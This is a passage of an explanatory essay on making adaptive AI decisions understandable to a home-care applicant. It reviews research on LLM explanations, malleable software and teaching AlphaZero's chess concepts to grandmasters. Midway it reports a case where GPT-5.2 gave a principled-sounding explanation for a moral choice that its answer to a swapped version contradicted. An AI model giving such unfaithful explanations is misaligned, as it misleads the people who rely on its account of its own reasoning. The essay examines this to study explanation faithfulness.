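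But false references are fairly easy to discover, because anyone can look them up. The regress stops wherever the assistant says something that a person can check without another machine. Ana knows whether a neighbour still does her shopping, so the assistant can safely point out that entry even if nobody knows how it was chosen. She cannot check a warning that an appeal would probably fail. If the warning wrongly deters her from appealing, nothing will later show her the mistake. A second assistant may not help much, since language models tend to share errors.

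Negotiation is harder to check than explanation. Suppose the assistant bargains with the office's system and returns with twelve hours, including two morning visits. Ana can understand the deal but can't tell whether a better one was available. She could tell the assistant never to accept fewer than twelve hours or give up a morning visit without asking her, but that protects only what she thought of in advance. It also matters who supplies the assistant, because if it belonged to the authority, the authority would have a system on both sides of the negotiation.

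### Whether explanations improve people's judgment

Most of these designs assume that people judge a result better once they have an explanation of it. Experiments testing this assumption have had mixed results. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing its large mistakes. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people agree with an AI system more often, whether or not it was right.

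Language models have made explanations far more fluent. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an argument about the problems but mostly couldn't solve them. They earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Each group of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers:

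| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People clearly accepted fewer wrong answers and more correct ones only when the answers came with arguments on both sides. People who saw the model's reasoning accepted many more correct answers and no more wrong ones, which is a better result than Palod and colleagues suggest when they conclude that the reasoning persuades people without informing them. With roughly 100 judgments of wrong answers in each group, a difference of four or even seven percentage points could be chance.

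Another result is more worrying for Ana. Participants rated the one-sided argument as the most helpful for understanding how the AI system had reached its answer, but a different model had written that argument afterwards, so it could not have been a record of that process.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course, or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and most also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Neutral explanations made people follow the predictions more often, but no style made them more accurate. Much of the extra agreement appeared to be with wrong predictions, which may explain why accuracy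 did not improve, but this comes from an unplanned analysis and is weaker evidence than the main result.

Still, language models' explanations can be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, a model's explanation of one answer helps to predict its answers to related questions. The predictors were other models, so people might do better or worse. About 7% of explanations from leading models, and 15% from small ones, were so misleading that every predictor got the next answer wrong. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die by doing nothing and killing four women by acting. It chose to do nothing and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to act, so the men died in both versions.

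The explanation sounded principled, and only the second question revealed that it wasn't. An office could test its own explanations the same way before sending them.

Ana also has an advantage over the people in these experiments, because she knows more about her own life than the model does. Participants had to decide whether an answer about chemistry or a stranger's income was right, and an explanation gave them little they could check. If an explanation names the facts the model used, Ana can compare them with what she knows, while an eloquent essay on why eleven hours is fair might only make her less likely to complain.

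### Software that people can reshape

People could also understand software better by helping to make it. The research lab Ink & Switch uses the term "malleable software" for software that anyone can adapt to their own needs with little effort. A spreadsheet is a familiar example, because its user can read a formula, change it and see the result immediately. Language models let people who can't write formulas make such changes by describing them in ordinary words.

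A related movement focuses on whose purposes software serves. *The Resonant Computing Manifesto* (Komoroske, 2025) says that AI should serve human agency and not "extractive scale". It predicts that computing will become "hyper-personalized" regardless, and asks whether this will keep people glued to screens or help them attend to what matters to them. According to the blog post *Resonant Computing*, the manifesto's five principles are that software should be private, dedicated, plural, adaptable and prosocial. The post is sympathetic but raises concerns about the models and data that personalisation relies on. Like Live Theory, the manifesto objects to imposing one structure on everyone, but it only states aims and offers no test of whether they can be met.

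If Ana could reshape the authority's website, she might put her hours and her file on the first page in large type and have the site phone her whenever anyone changed an entry. She would understand these changes because she had asked for them, but she might not understand the program that a language model wrote to make them. If the phone never rang, she couldn't tell whether her file was unchanged or the program was broken, so she would need a way to test the program, such as changing an entry herself.

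She can't reshape the rule that sets her hours, however. If every applicant could edit it, everyone would ask for more. Reshaping works for tools that serve one person, and much less well for systems that divide something between people. (Even with personal tools there is a cost, because a welfare adviser can't easily help over the telephone if every applicant's website looks different.)

A group could still reshape a shared rule. Suppose 150 applicants in Ana's town live above the ground floor without a lift, two flights up on average, and the published formula gives them one hour a week per flight. A residents' association proposes an hour and a half. Software could apply the proposal to last year's cases and calculate that it would add 150 hours a week (150 × 2 × 0.5). The councillors could then vote knowing who would gain and how many more hours the change would require. This requires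 a formula that people can read, so it would work for the published core but not for an opaque model on top of it.

### Learning the machine's concepts

All the designs so far try to make the system easier for people to understand. It might also be possible to teach people what the system has learned. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without human games and became stronger than any human player.

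The researchers represented each concept as a direction among the numbers inside AlphaZero's network, and preferred directions that used as few of those numbers as possible. They then kept a concept only if it contained something present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and if another AI system could learn it from examples. Nobody had to name the concept or describe it in words.

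Four grandmasters, among the best players in the world, then went through three stages. They first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and its calculations. Finally they solved new puzzles about the same concepts. The scores show how often they chose AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
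| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

One of the concepts involved improving one's own position while restricting the opponent's, often on both sides of the board at once. In one line of play, White moves a bishop only to provoke a small pawn move, which later makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile. The grandmaster who studied this concept found none of AlphaZero's four plans before studying it and two afterwards. The grandmaster had called one of the ideas "not natural".

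All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. The first three each attempted about twelve puzzles before the lesson and twelve after, and the largest gain was five puzzles. The fourth gained one puzzle out of about sixteen. There was no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's moves, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. One concept, putting space ahead of winning back material, was not learned at all. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a similar one afterwards.

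Still, the study shows that some opacity that looks permanent may persist only because no one has taught people what the model learned. Office B's model might have learned that stairs and a weak heart together create far more need than either does alone. Officials could study a dozen past cases that show the pattern, then estimate the hours for a dozen new ones. If they learned the pattern, they could use it to give reasons. An official could tell Ana that someone should be with her on the stairs on bad days, and the authority could add the pattern to its published formula.

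Chess is a favourable case because a better move tends to win more games, and home care has no measure of success that clear. If the office tested its officials only by whether they agreed with the model, it might teach them the model's mistakes, such as rating pneumonia as less dangerous for people with asthma. Teaching is also slow, and a model that changes every month could change again before the officials had finished the course. Ana would also depend on an official to learn the concept and explain it to her, whereas the grandmasters never had to put what they learned into words.

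| Proposal | What the person can understand | What stays adaptive | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanations | Which changes to their record would change the result | The whole model | The nearest change may be impossible, or may hide the mistake |
| Published core | The guaranteed hours and the limits | Anything the model adds above the core | A generous core is expensive, and a cheap one protects little |
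| Contestability by design | The facts used, what they did, and the reply to a challenge | The whole model, with corrections | Many people lack the time, money or knowledge to challenge |
| AI intermediaries | Whatever the assistant says that they can check themselves | The office's model and the assistant | Bad advice can leave nothing to check |
| Software that users can reshape | The changes they asked for | Tools for one person or an agreed group | One person can't rewrite a rule that divides things between people |
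| Concept teaching | Patterns that experts have learned and can put into words | The model, and the experts' own judgment | Some concepts don't get through, and false ones might |
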